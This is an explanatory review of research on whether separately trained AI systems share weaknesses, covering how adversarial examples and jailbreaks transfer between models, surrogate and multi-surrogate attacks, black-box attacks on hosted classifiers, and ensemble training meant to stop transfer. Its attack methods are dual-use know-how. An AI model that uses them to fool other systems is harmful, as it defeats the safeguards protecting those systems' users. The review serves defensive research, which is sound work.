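# Does Diversity Among Separately Trained AI Systems Stop Attacks From Spreading Between Them?

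## What it means for an attack to spread, and why difference might stop it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or forbidden output. An image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel an altered copy that looks identical to the human eye. Early studies also found that an adversarial example built against one model often fools another model that the attacker has never had access to. Researchers call this *transfer*, and it means that one successful attack can work against many models.

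How far an attack spreads depends first on how many of the systems are copies of one model. Copies have the same parameters, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, so an input that breaks one copy should break the rest, apart from differences caused by randomness in the output or filters that each operator has added. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how a single adversarial prompt can make every agent in a team fail at once when they all run on the same model, and how their agreement then looks like confirmation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one flaw can affect several sectors at once.

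It is easier to predict whether an attack will spread between copies of one system than between individually trained systems, whose parameters each come from their own training run. Separate training might give systems separate weaknesses. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that even models that look independent may share vulnerabilities, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways.

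### The attacker's position

An attacker builds an attack on a *source model* and then uses it against a *target model*. An attacker who cannot inspect the target needs a stand-in for it, called a *surrogate*. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes a strict version of this, in which the attacker never queries the target before attacking it. The attacker knows what sort of input the target takes, collects similar data, trains a surrogate on it, perfects the attack on the surrogate, and then sends the result to the target.

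NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. White-box attacks assume full knowledge of the system. Black-box attacks assume little or none, though the attacker may be able to submit queries and read the answers. For transfer, the useful distinction is whether the attacker can read the model's parameters (white-box) or sees only inputs and outputs (black-box). In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows what defence the attack will meet and designs it accordingly. Diversity is a defence, so an attacker may know about it and plan for it.

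People who attack language models usually want a forbidden answer more than a wrong one. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model comply with a request that its safety training should make it refuse. A *universal* jailbreak works for many different requests.

### What carries over

People say that an attack "works on" a second model when quite different things have happened.

Sometimes an attacker can send the same altered image or text to a second model and make it fail too. This is called *input transfer*. Attacking each additional system takes almost no extra work, so input transfer could spread an attack to a thousand systems in an afternoon.

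In *strategy transfer*, only the idea behind an attack carries over to other models. Suppose someone finds that a model is more likely to comply with a harmful request when it is framed as fiction. The exact wording may fail on another model, while a new story based on the same idea succeeds. The attacker has to do some work for each new target, though probably less than for the first.

In *procedure transfer*, the attacker runs the same search program separately against each target and finds a different successful input each time. This takes time and requires some form of access to each target. Success against several models is weak evidence that they resemble each other, because the search would also succeed against two models with nothing in common if each had some weakness it could find.

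Diversity bears most directly on input transfer. Against an attacker who searches for a new attack on each target, it can at most make them repeat the effort every time. A published success rate therefore means little unless we know which of these events it counts.

### How two models can differ

Separately trained models can differ a little or a lot. In the mildest case, two models train on identical data but start from different random parameter values, so they finish with different parameters. The training data may also differ, although two halves of one photo collection are much more alike than two collections gathered for different purposes. Developers may also choose different architectures (the layout of a model's layers and connections) or training settings, such as how long to train and how heavily to penalise complexity.

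Systems can also share a base model, which is a trained model that developers use to make others by further training. If two companies download the same base model and each train it further, most of what their systems learned has a common origin. Two systems may be closely related even if they have different architectures and owners and share no parameters. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) raises the worry that a large model's defects pass silently to every model distilled from it.

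### A formula for transfer

For inputs made of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, a short formula gives the effect of a small attack on a model it was not designed for. The formula uses a model's *loss* and the *gradient* of that loss. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer to an input is, so an attacker tries to raise it. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per pixel, giving how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value increases. If the gradient is drawn as an arrow, it points towards the combination of pixel changes that raises the loss fastest, and its length is how fast the loss rises in that direction.

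The attacker has a budget for change, ε, and can see only the surrogate. The best small move is a step of size ε along the surrogate's gradient. But the target has its own gradient, which may point elsewhere, and only the part of the step that lies along the target's gradient does any harm there. Demontis and colleagues show that, for changes measured as straight-line distance,

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ

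where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients line up, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. If the surrogate and the target are the same model, the cosine is 1 and the formula gives the white-box attack, the most that a step of that size can do.

If ε = 0.5 and the target's gradient has length 4, a white-box attack raises the loss by 0.5 × 4 × 1 = 2. If the attacker instead uses a surrogate whose gradient points 60 degrees away from the target's, the cosine is 0.5 and the loss rises by 1. At 84 degrees the cosine is about 0.1 and the loss rises by only 0.2. If the target gives wrong answers once its loss has risen by 0.8, the attack transfers at 60 degrees but not at 84. The attacker can still succeed at 84 degrees by making the change four times as large, though somebody might notice it. The original step would also work at 84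 degrees against a steeper target, with a gradient of length 20, since 0.5 × 20 × 0.1 = 1.

So even dissimilar models can be fooled by the same input if the target is fragile enough. The formula contains the length of the target's gradient but not the length of the source's. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (Adam, Smirnov and colleagues, 2019) uses this to explain why an attack may pass easily from model A to model B but poorly from B to A.

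How well an attack spreads also depends on the surrogate. A complex surrogate can have an irregular loss, and an attack that exploits one of those irregularities may fail even on the same kind of model trained on a fresh sample of data. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks built on simpler surrogates, which have smoother losses, usually spread better.

When two models' gradients are at right angles, an input built against one model leaves the other alone. But Adam and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows both models can hurt both by stepping along the average of the two gradients, and they estimate that this only doubles the change required. Measured in straight-line distance, the change needed is even smaller, about 1.4 times the original if the gradients have equal length. By the same arithmetic, it is about 3.2 times the original for ten models whose gradients are all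 at right angles. Since the original change was often invisible, these increases are not much of a barrier. Opposed gradients would rule out a shared one-step attack on a pair of models, but training two models separately does nothing to push their gradients in opposite directions.

All of this assumes that the loss changes linearly with the input, which is reasonable for small changes but less accurate for large ones. Text is made of whole words and word fragments, which can't be changed by tiny amounts, so for jailbreaks the formula offers an intuition at best.

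### The case for varied software

Computer security researchers made this argument before machine learning researchers did. If nearly every computer runs the same operating system, one exploit works on nearly all of them. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that this made the dominance of Microsoft's products a security risk. In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, a follow-up from about two years later, Geer writes that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word "monoculture" for this idea, in 1997.

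The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single crop species can fail all at once. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think people rely too much on that comparison. They consider a single algorithm that makes all the decisions in some domain, such as hiring, and conclude that this is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Their paper is not about attacks, but the caution is fair, and some arithmetic shows where the comparison with farming holds and where it misleads.

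Suppose an attacker breaches one of 1,000 systems and sends the same input to the other 999. If the systems are exact copies, all 1,000 are breached. If they differ and the input works on 60% of the others, the total is about 600, including the first. If it works on 5%, the total is about 51. By this calculation, diversity is clearly worth having.

Now suppose an attacker needs to get into only one of ten systems, each with an independent 10% chance of having a certain kind of weakness. The chance that at least one is weak is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the ten were copies of one model, the chance would be 10%, because either all of them would be weak or none would. The average number of weak systems is one in both cases, but diversity makes it more likely that at least one system is weak and much less likely that most are. The chance that six or more of the ten are weak is 10% for the copies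 and about one in 6,800 for the varied set.

Which of these matters depends on the attacker's goal. A varied set of systems makes it harder to bring down a whole sector or to outvote a panel of models that check one another, but easier to break in when the attacker needs only one system and can choose which.

### Do separately made systems fail separately?

The second calculation assumed that the ten systems' weaknesses were independent. Software engineers once relied on the same assumption. In *N-version programming*, several teams write their own versions of the same program without talking to one another. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong at the same time.

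In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening missile. The programs then ran on a million random test cases. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed together on two tests. The paper's test statistic implies that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests.

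Some parts of the programming problem seem to have been hard in a way that led different people to the same mistake. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed turned up at both universities, so being taught at the same place does not explain them. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either, which had already been debugged in earlier use.

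Proponents of the method, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent it, objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that a NASA-led group with 20 programs and a different development method had reached the same conclusion. They also reported that seemingly unrelated errors in different parts of different programs could make those programs fail on the same input, so two systems can look different on inspection and still fail together.

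Voting still reduced failures. In the original experiment, votes among three programs failed on about 40 tests in a million, while a single program failed on about 700. If the programs had failed independently, the votes would have failed on about one in a million.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. They obtained 48 working programs from five agent systems in three programming languages, and counted 429 joint failures, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agents and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Much of this came from one geometry error, in which many programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

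Voting helped again by removing mistakes that only one member of a trio made. It cut the average from 387 failures per million to 131, and more than two thirds of all possible trios never failed. But voting had almost no effect on the mistake that members shared, so the trios that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419 for any trio.

Both experiments used a single specification and tested programs rather than neural networks. They also drew their inputs at random, while an attacker searches for an input that breaks several systems together. An engineer would consider 1,255 bad cases in a million a small number, but an attacker needs to find only one.

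An attacker can also try more than one input. If each input has a 5% transfer rate and their successes are independent, twenty inputs would together breach about 64% of the targets. For this reason, *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* proposes judging a pool of models by the number of distinct attacks needed to compromise it. That number is one for a pool of copies and ten for a pool of ten models with no weakness in common, and separately trained models could fall anywhere in between.

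## Image classifiers trained separately for the same task

Researchers discovered transfer in image classifiers, and most work on its causes has used these classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. Many of the altered images also fooled separately trained networks, although the researchers had thought it natural to expect such changes to be accidents of a single training run.

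Szegedy and colleagues' most telling test used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They split the 60,000 training images in half, trained two networks of different sizes on the first half, and trained a third network on the second half. All three mislabelled only about 2% of ordinary test images. The researchers then altered the test images just enough for one network to get every one of them wrong, and tested the other two on the altered images. They also tried larger versions of the same changes. The table shows how often the other networks failed and the typical change per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

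| Typical change per pixel | Other network trained on the same half | Network trained on the other half | Random noise of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.06 (smallest that works) | 6–26% | 5–8% | 2–3% |
| 0.1 | 96–98% | 22–50% | about 3% |

An image altered as little as possible lies only just inside the region that the first network gets wrong, so a second network that differs slightly can still get it right. The larger changes made this less likely. Training on different images cut the failure rate from nearly 100% to between about a fifth and a half, but the two sets of images were halves of one collection and differed very little.

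A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered the first explanation of why attacks spread between models. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, whereas earlier attempts to explain the vulnerability had blamed the networks' complexity. In a linear function, thousands of tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the output if they all push it the same way. If separately trained models learn roughly the same linear function, the same changes fool all of them.

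### Transfer between different kinds of algorithm

On this account, transfer should not be limited to neural networks. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested five kinds of learning algorithm on MNIST: neural networks; logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixel values; support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between classes; decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions; and nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training images.

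They first trained five models of each kind, one on each of five separate sets of 10,000 images. Attacks transferred more than 94% of the time between logistic regression models and at least 49% of the time between neural networks. The other three algorithms were more resistant.

They then trained one model of each of the five kinds on the full training set and tested whether images altered to fool one model also fooled the others. Images built against the logistic regression model fooled the support vector machine 91% of the time and the decision tree 87% of the time. The neural network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying between under 1% and 38% of the images, depending on which model they were built against. A majority vote of all five models was wrong on 44% of the images built against logistic regression, though the five algorithms work in different ways.

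The main attack shifted pixels by 25 to 30% of the range from black to white, which is large enough for people to see and several times the changes in the earlier study. The attacks built on decision trees made much smaller changes than the rest, so the rates for different sources are not strictly comparable.

Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing what kind of model either company used. For each classifier, they sent 800 queries, trained a logistic regression surrogate on the answers, and used the surrogate to alter images. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96% of the altered images and Google's 89%. Because each surrogate learned from its target's answers, this is weaker evidence about models developed independently.

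### Attack directions that two models share

By 2017 researchers knew that attacks often transferred between models, but not how much two models' weaknesses overlapped. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured this overlap by counting attack directions.

An attacker seldom needs the fastest possible rise in loss, which only a step along the gradient gives. Suppose an attack succeeds if it achieves a fraction α of the rise that the best direction would give. Then, for small changes, any direction will do if the cosine of its angle to the gradient is at least α. To avoid counting nearly identical directions twice, Tramèr and colleagues counted only directions at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines between one arrow and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If k directions each have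 a cosine of at least α, then kα² ≤ 1, so

k ≤ 1/α²

They proved that an attacker can always reach this limit, rounded down to a whole number, if the image has at least that many pixels. An attack that needs half of the maximum rise can use four perpendicular directions, and one that needs a fifth can use 25.

For each test image, they computed the source model's gradient, built the largest such set of changes and checked which of them fooled the source. They did not know α in advance, so they tried several values and kept the set with the most successes. Then they tested the same changes on the target model.

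For two simple neural networks of different depths, about 44 directions per image fooled the source, and about 25 of those also fooled the target. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and so 784 perpendicular directions, so chance would produce far less overlap. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. Two convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, shared fewer directions. About 15 worked on the source and only about two of those worked on the target, but random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

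The changes in this experiment had a straight-line size of up to 5, or about 0.18 per pixel, three times the smallest changes of Szegedy and colleagues. The extra size matters because an attacker who goes a little further than necessary to fool the first model will usually fool the second. Tramèr and colleagues started from a test image, moved in an attack direction, and recorded how far they had to go before each model changed its answer. For a pair of neural networks, the first model changed its answer after an average distance of 1.64, and the distances for the two models differed by only 0.32 on average.

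The gap was still only 0.63 when the target had gone through *adversarial training*, a defence in which developers train a model on attacked images. The attacker could move a distance of 5, so the gap was far too small to stop transfer.

### Two accurate models with different weak points

Tramèr and colleagues also examined the hypothesis that if two models are both accurate and both easy to fool, attacks on one will transfer to the other. If this were true, training models separately could never stop attacks from spreading between them, and each model would have to be robust on its own.

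On some tasks, an attacker can fool separately trained models with data but no surrogate model. Tramèr and colleagues attacked models that distinguish 3s from 7s by taking the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and shifting every image along it towards the wrong digit. This reduced accuracy from 98% to 39% for a linear model, from 99% to 43% for a neural network, and from almost 100% to 76% for a convolutional network.

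They then constructed a dataset on which the hypothesis fails. They started with a linear model, which adds up weighted pixel values, and a quadratic model, which can also multiply pairs of pixels. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, both models were more than 98% accurate, and attacks transferred between them over 60% of the time. Next they allowed pixels to take negative values and planted a signal in two pixels at the centre of every image. The two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

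The product of the two pixels is now negative for every 3 and positive for every 7, so it identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can compute that product, but a linear model cannot and gains nothing from either pixel alone, so it must still rely on the digit's shape. After training on the new images, both models were still easy to fool. Small changes to the strokes fooled the linear model, and changing whether the two central pixels had the same sign fooled the quadratic one. Neither attack worked on the other model.

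This counterexample refutes the hypothesis. Accuracy and fragility are not enough for an attack to transfer, because the two models must also rely on the same patterns. The example is artificial, however, since the researchers planted the signal and chose one model that could not use it. They left open whether any natural dataset has this property. An attacker who knew about both models could also fool them together by combining both changes in one image.

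### Weaknesses that come from the data

Attacks may transfer between separately trained models because the models often rely on the same patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced this shared reliance to the data.

They define a *feature* as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for how furry the image looks. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, which means it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary images, but a tiny change can reverse its agreement with the label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will pick up both robust and non-robust features.

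Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, to show that non-robust features exist in real photographs. They first trained an ordinary classifier on these pictures. Then they chose a target class for each training image, altered the image imperceptibly until the classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that anyone would recognise as a dog might now be labelled "frog". They then trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

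When they chose the target classes at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In a harder version, they chose the target by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog was labeled "frog". A network that learned the visible shapes in these pictures would call real dogs frogs, and so would do worse than guessing. The new network still scored 43.7%.

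Only the imperceptible changes linked pictures to the right labels in the second dataset, so they must have contained patterns that help identify frogs in unaltered photographs. Because these patterns are in the data rather than specific to one network, any network trained on similar photographs is likely to learn many of them, and an attack that reverses them should work on all such networks.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this last step by training five architectures on relabelled images made with a network called ResNet-50. Attacks designed for ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. This matches the theory, though five architectures is a small sample.

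### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published several responses that same year, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses*. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) objected that the altered images might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh trained a simple classifier on robust features alone and got 23.5% accuracy from the random-label dataset, so some of the 63.3% probably came from such traces. The fixed-rule dataset gave only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-rule version to exclude this explanation, and Goh agreed that the fixed-rule result was better supported.

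Wallace (2019) argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the new network was learning to copy the old one, and that the imperceptible changes were unnecessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and gave them its wrong labels without altering the images. A new network trained only on these mislabeled images classified 49.7% of ordinary test images correctly. The reply was that this is the same phenomenon, in which useful features pass from one network to the other, as Ilyas and colleagues had proposed. For example, if a half-trained network calls a horse on grass a frog because the picture is green, the wrong label still teaches the new network that frogs tend to appear against green backgrounds.

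*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raised the most important objection for transfer. Nakkiran built attacks that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starts, gave the right answer. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, while ordinary attacks of the same size transferred 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the non-transferring attacks, and the new network scored 2.5% on ordinary images. So a network also has weaknesses of its own that are unrelated to useful patterns in the data.

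Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had never meant to claim otherwise. They pointed out that the result strengthens the link between transfer and the data, since the attacks that did not transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing useful. They added that the data alone do not determine whether attacks transfer, because some architectures may be unable to learn a given non-robust feature. This leaves some room for diversity to help.

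### Similar features in networks with different parameters

Two networks can have very different parameters and still compute nearly the same function. Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of convolutional networks on MNIST and varied the distance between their parameters. This distance did not affect how often attacks transferred.

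They then compared the features each network used to classify images, which are numbers produced in one of its late layers. The two sets of features had an almost perfect linear correlation, on attacked images as well as ordinary ones. One network's features were nearly a rotated, stretched and shifted copy of the other's. Different parameters are therefore poor evidence that two systems have different weaknesses.

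To test whether this similarity causes transfer, Wiedeman and Wang trained more pairs of networks, with each pair trained together under a penalty for correlated features. Attacks then transferred considerably less, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. The benefit shrank as the attacks grew larger. This is better evidence of a cause than the similarity itself, because they changed the correlation instead of only observing it. They suspected that the penalty pushed the networks to learn different non-robust features, but did not show that directly. The penalty requires training the two networks together, which separate developers would not normally do.

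### Where the explanation stands

More recent work keeps the idea of shared non-robust features but uses it to explain a narrower range of attacks. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. They then asked what share of ordinary attacks exploits patterns in the data and what share exploits quirks of one network.

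They attacked a network and measured how much each successful attack disturbed the combined output of four others, which had the same design but different random starts. A score of 0 means no disturbance, and 1 means as much disturbance as replacing the picture with a real one from the other class. When the attacker could change each pixel by only one step out of 255, 64% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1, so they were largely specific to the network under attack. That share fell to 40% at three steps, 15% at five, and 0.2% at eight.

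This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that the smallest changes rarely transferred and slightly larger ones often did. Separate training therefore protects best against the smallest changes, and an attacker can avoid that protection by making a somewhat larger one. However, the four comparison networks differed only in their random starts, and more varied networks might share fewer weaknesses.

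A rival account of what the networks share is based on *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart, so changing one feature disturbs others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that correlations in the data constrain how these features overlap, so separately trained networks develop similar overlaps and therefore similar weaknesses. When the researchers removed superposition from their model, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Ilyas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, but in both, the data is a source of the similarity.

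The kinds of difference that limit transfer may depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared classifiers built to detect AI-generated images. For one attack method, transfer depended more on whether two detectors had the same *backbone*, the main network that a developer adapts to a task. For another, it depended more on whether they had the same earlier training and data. A detector may therefore resist attacks built on one surrogate model only because the two are poorly matched, and still be fooled by attacks built on a closer match.

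Making each model more robust can make a group of models more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found almost no similarity between the sensitive regions of ordinary classifiers, but consistent similarity between those of adversarially trained ones, even when their architectures differed. Attacks also transferred better between the adversarially trained classifiers. This may be because adversarial training removes many of the patterns a network could rely on, leaving different networks with the same few.

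How well an attack transfers depends partly on the surrogate model used to create it. In a study of 36 models, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks from adversarially trained surrogates transferred much better than attacks from ordinary ones, including when all the targets were adversarially trained. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that robust surrogates are worse than ordinary ones against ordinary targets. The two findings are compatible if attacks transfer best between models trained similarly.

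### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attacker who doesn't know which surrogate matches the target can use several and look for one change that fools them all. The formula for small attacks shows why this helps. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a part that all models share and a part unique to that model, and that the unique parts are at right angles to one another and to the shared part. Averaging the gradients of many surrogates keeps the shared part intact and mostly averages out the unique parts.

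For example, if the shared part makes up a tenth of each gradient's squared length, the cosine between any two models' gradients is 0.1, and an attack built on one surrogate has a tenth of its white-box effect on the target. Averaging ten surrogates raises the cosine to about 0.23, and it approaches 0.32 as the number of surrogates grows. If fooling the target with one surrogate requires a change four times the attacker's budget, it requires about 1.7 times the budget with ten surrogates and about 1.3 times with a very large number. Averaging any number of surrogates would not help if the gradients had no shared part.

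This also explains why the attacker wants surrogates of different designs. Ten surrogates of the same design may share quirks that the target lacks, and averaging over the surrogates does not remove those quirks.

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) gives a theory of attacks built using several surrogate models. It treats the target as a random draw from all the models that a training process could produce. The ideal attack would do the most damage on average across all of those models. The attacker has only a sample of them, as a pollster has only a sample of voters, and so can only maximise the average damage to N surrogates. The *transferability error* is the amount by which the resulting attack falls short of the ideal.

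Yao and colleagues first show that an attack's average damage, measured as the squared difference between a model's output and the correct answer, equals the damage to the models' average output plus the variance of their outputs. Suppose the correct output is 1 and an altered image makes two models output −1 and 0. Their squared errors are 4 and 1, which average 2.5. The average output is −0.5, with a squared error of 2.25, and the variance is the other 0.25. They conclude that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse, though they note that it is hard to maximise both together. But the equation holds for any set of models, so it does not by itself prove that a more varied set of surrogates works better.

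The case for variety rests more on their second result, an upper bound on the error. Leaving out the exact constants, it has the form

transferability error ≤ 4R + √(c(k + ln H)/N)

and it holds with a probability that the user chooses, which affects k. R measures how easily an altered image can exploit the peculiarities of the particular surrogates in the sample. For the standard networks that Yao and colleagues analyse, their limit on R shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and it is lower for simpler models. H measures how much the surrogates' parameters depend on one another. It equals 1 when they are independent, which makes ln H zero, and it grows as they become more dependent. If H and the complexity of the models stay the same, going from four surrogates to sixteen halves the bound.

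The theory therefore supports using more surrogates, making them less dependent on one another, and keeping them simple where complex ones would overfit. It only gives an upper limit on the error. The basic version assumes that the target comes from the same population as the surrogates, but Yao and colleagues describe an extension to targets that do not.

In their experiments, they trained 54 small networks, with six architectures and various training settings, and used them to attack a larger network of a different design. The success rate rose as they added more of these surrogates, up to 18 in a single attack. But the variance term was small, about a hundredth the size of the other term on CIFAR-10, and it sometimes fell as the number of surrogates grew. Most of the gain came from damage to the models' average output.

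*Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) drew surrogate models from a pool of 64 public image classifiers that differed in architecture, settings and training data. As the number of surrogates grew, the attack success rate rose steadily and the attacker's remaining loss on the target fell exponentially, faster than earlier theoretical bounds implied. Anyone can download such models, so each new kind of classifier released also gives attackers a set of surrogates that better represents the models they have not seen.

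## Groups of classifiers trained together to fail differently

Some researchers train several classifiers together and penalise them for sharing weaknesses. Most then combine the classifiers into an *ensemble*, which gives one answer by averaging its members' outputs or taking a vote.

Researchers can test an ensemble by attacking one member and checking whether the others also fail, which shows how far an attack would spread through a varied population. They can also attack the whole ensemble, using every member's parameters, and measure its *robust accuracy*, the share of images it still classifies correctly. The two tests can give very different results, because members that resist attacks designed against each other may all fail under an attack designed against the whole group.

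These studies measure an attack's strength by the largest change it may make to any one pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03.

### Diversity in the wrong answers

A classifier with ten classes outputs ten probabilities. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained the members of an ensemble to agree on the right class but differ in how they spread the remaining probability over the other nine.

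To measure this, they drop the probability of the right class and treat each member's other nine numbers as an arrow, scaled to length 1. The diversity D is the squared volume that the members' arrows span. For two members, D = 1 − cos²φ, where φ is the angle between their arrows. It is 0 if both spread their remaining probability in the same proportions and 1 if the arrows are at right angles. Training minimises

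sum of the members' ordinary losses − α × H − β × log D

where α and β are weights and H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which grows as the probability spreads more evenly. Pang and colleagues proved that the entropy term is necessary. Without it, the best solution is for every member to put all its probability on the right class, which leaves nothing to diversify. With it, three members would ideally each use a different three of the nine wrong classes. For a picture of a dog, one might use cat, deer and horse, another frog, bird and ship, and another plane, car and truck. An attack that pushes one member towards "frog" should then find it harder to push the others the same way.

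They tested ensembles of three small networks on CIFAR-10 by attacking the whole ensemble. The new training raised robust accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4% against image changes of up to 0.01, and from 6.6% to 30.4% against changes of up to 0.02. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall.

### Gradients that point in different directions

Because small attacks transfer best when two models' gradients line up, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalised members for having similar gradients. Their training minimises

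average ordinary loss + λ × log Σ exp(cos θ)

where θ is the angle between two members' gradients, the sum runs over all pairs of members, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm and exponential give a smooth approximation to the largest cosine in the group, so the most closely aligned pairs count most.

The attacker could not see the ensemble's parameters but knew its design and training data, and built attacks on a surrogate ensemble. For five networks on CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 0.03, accuracy under the most successful of several attacks rose from 8.6% to 50.0%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. With changes of up to 0.09, accuracy under attack rose only from 3.2% to 11.7%.

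Adversarial training on images made to fool other networks worked better than the gradient penalty. In a test with a simpler network design and changes of up to 0.03, accuracy under the most successful attack was 35.0% with the gradient penalty, 59.9% with this adversarial training and 66.9% with both.

### Keeping non-robust features apart

Ensemble members can give different wrong answers, or have different gradients, and still rely on the same non-robust features. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) directly tried to make members rely on different non-robust features.

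Take a picture of a dog and a picture of a frog. For member i, the training procedure looks for an altered dog picture z that produces nearly the same numbers as the frog in one of the member's layers:

z = the image within ε of the dog that minimises ‖fᵢ(z) − fᵢ(frog)‖²

where fᵢ gives the numbers in that layer. A person would still see a dog in z, but member i will probably label it "frog". The procedure then trains every other member to label z "dog". In full, member j minimises

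Σ over all other members i of lossⱼ(zᵢ, "dog")

and all the members take turns. Each one learns to ignore the imperceptible patterns that mislead the others. Ordinary adversarial training would also train each member on attacks against itself, which discourages it from using non-robust features at all. Here a member can keep some of its own, as long as the others do not share them, and this helps to preserve accuracy on ordinary images.

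Yang and colleagues compared three-member ensembles on CIFAR-10, using attacks that changed the images by up to 0.03. With their method, only 3–6% of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60–70% for the prediction-diversity method and more than 80% between two of the three members trained with the gradient penalty. So training can nearly stop transfer between members, at least for attacks of this size. But Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the ensemble's robust accuracy was still low when the attacker could see every member, because their method spreads weaknesses among the members without removing them.

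A later method, LAFED, makes the members' internal representations less similar, according to *Learning from Peers* (2025).

### Why different gradients are not enough

A gradient describes the loss at one point, and the loss may curve as soon as the attacker moves away from it. *TRS* (2021) illustrates the problem with two jagged decision boundaries that are at right angles almost everywhere but lie so close together that an attacker who crosses one has usually crossed the other. The paper therefore proves a limit on transfer that depends on both the angle between the classifiers' gradients and how quickly those gradients change.

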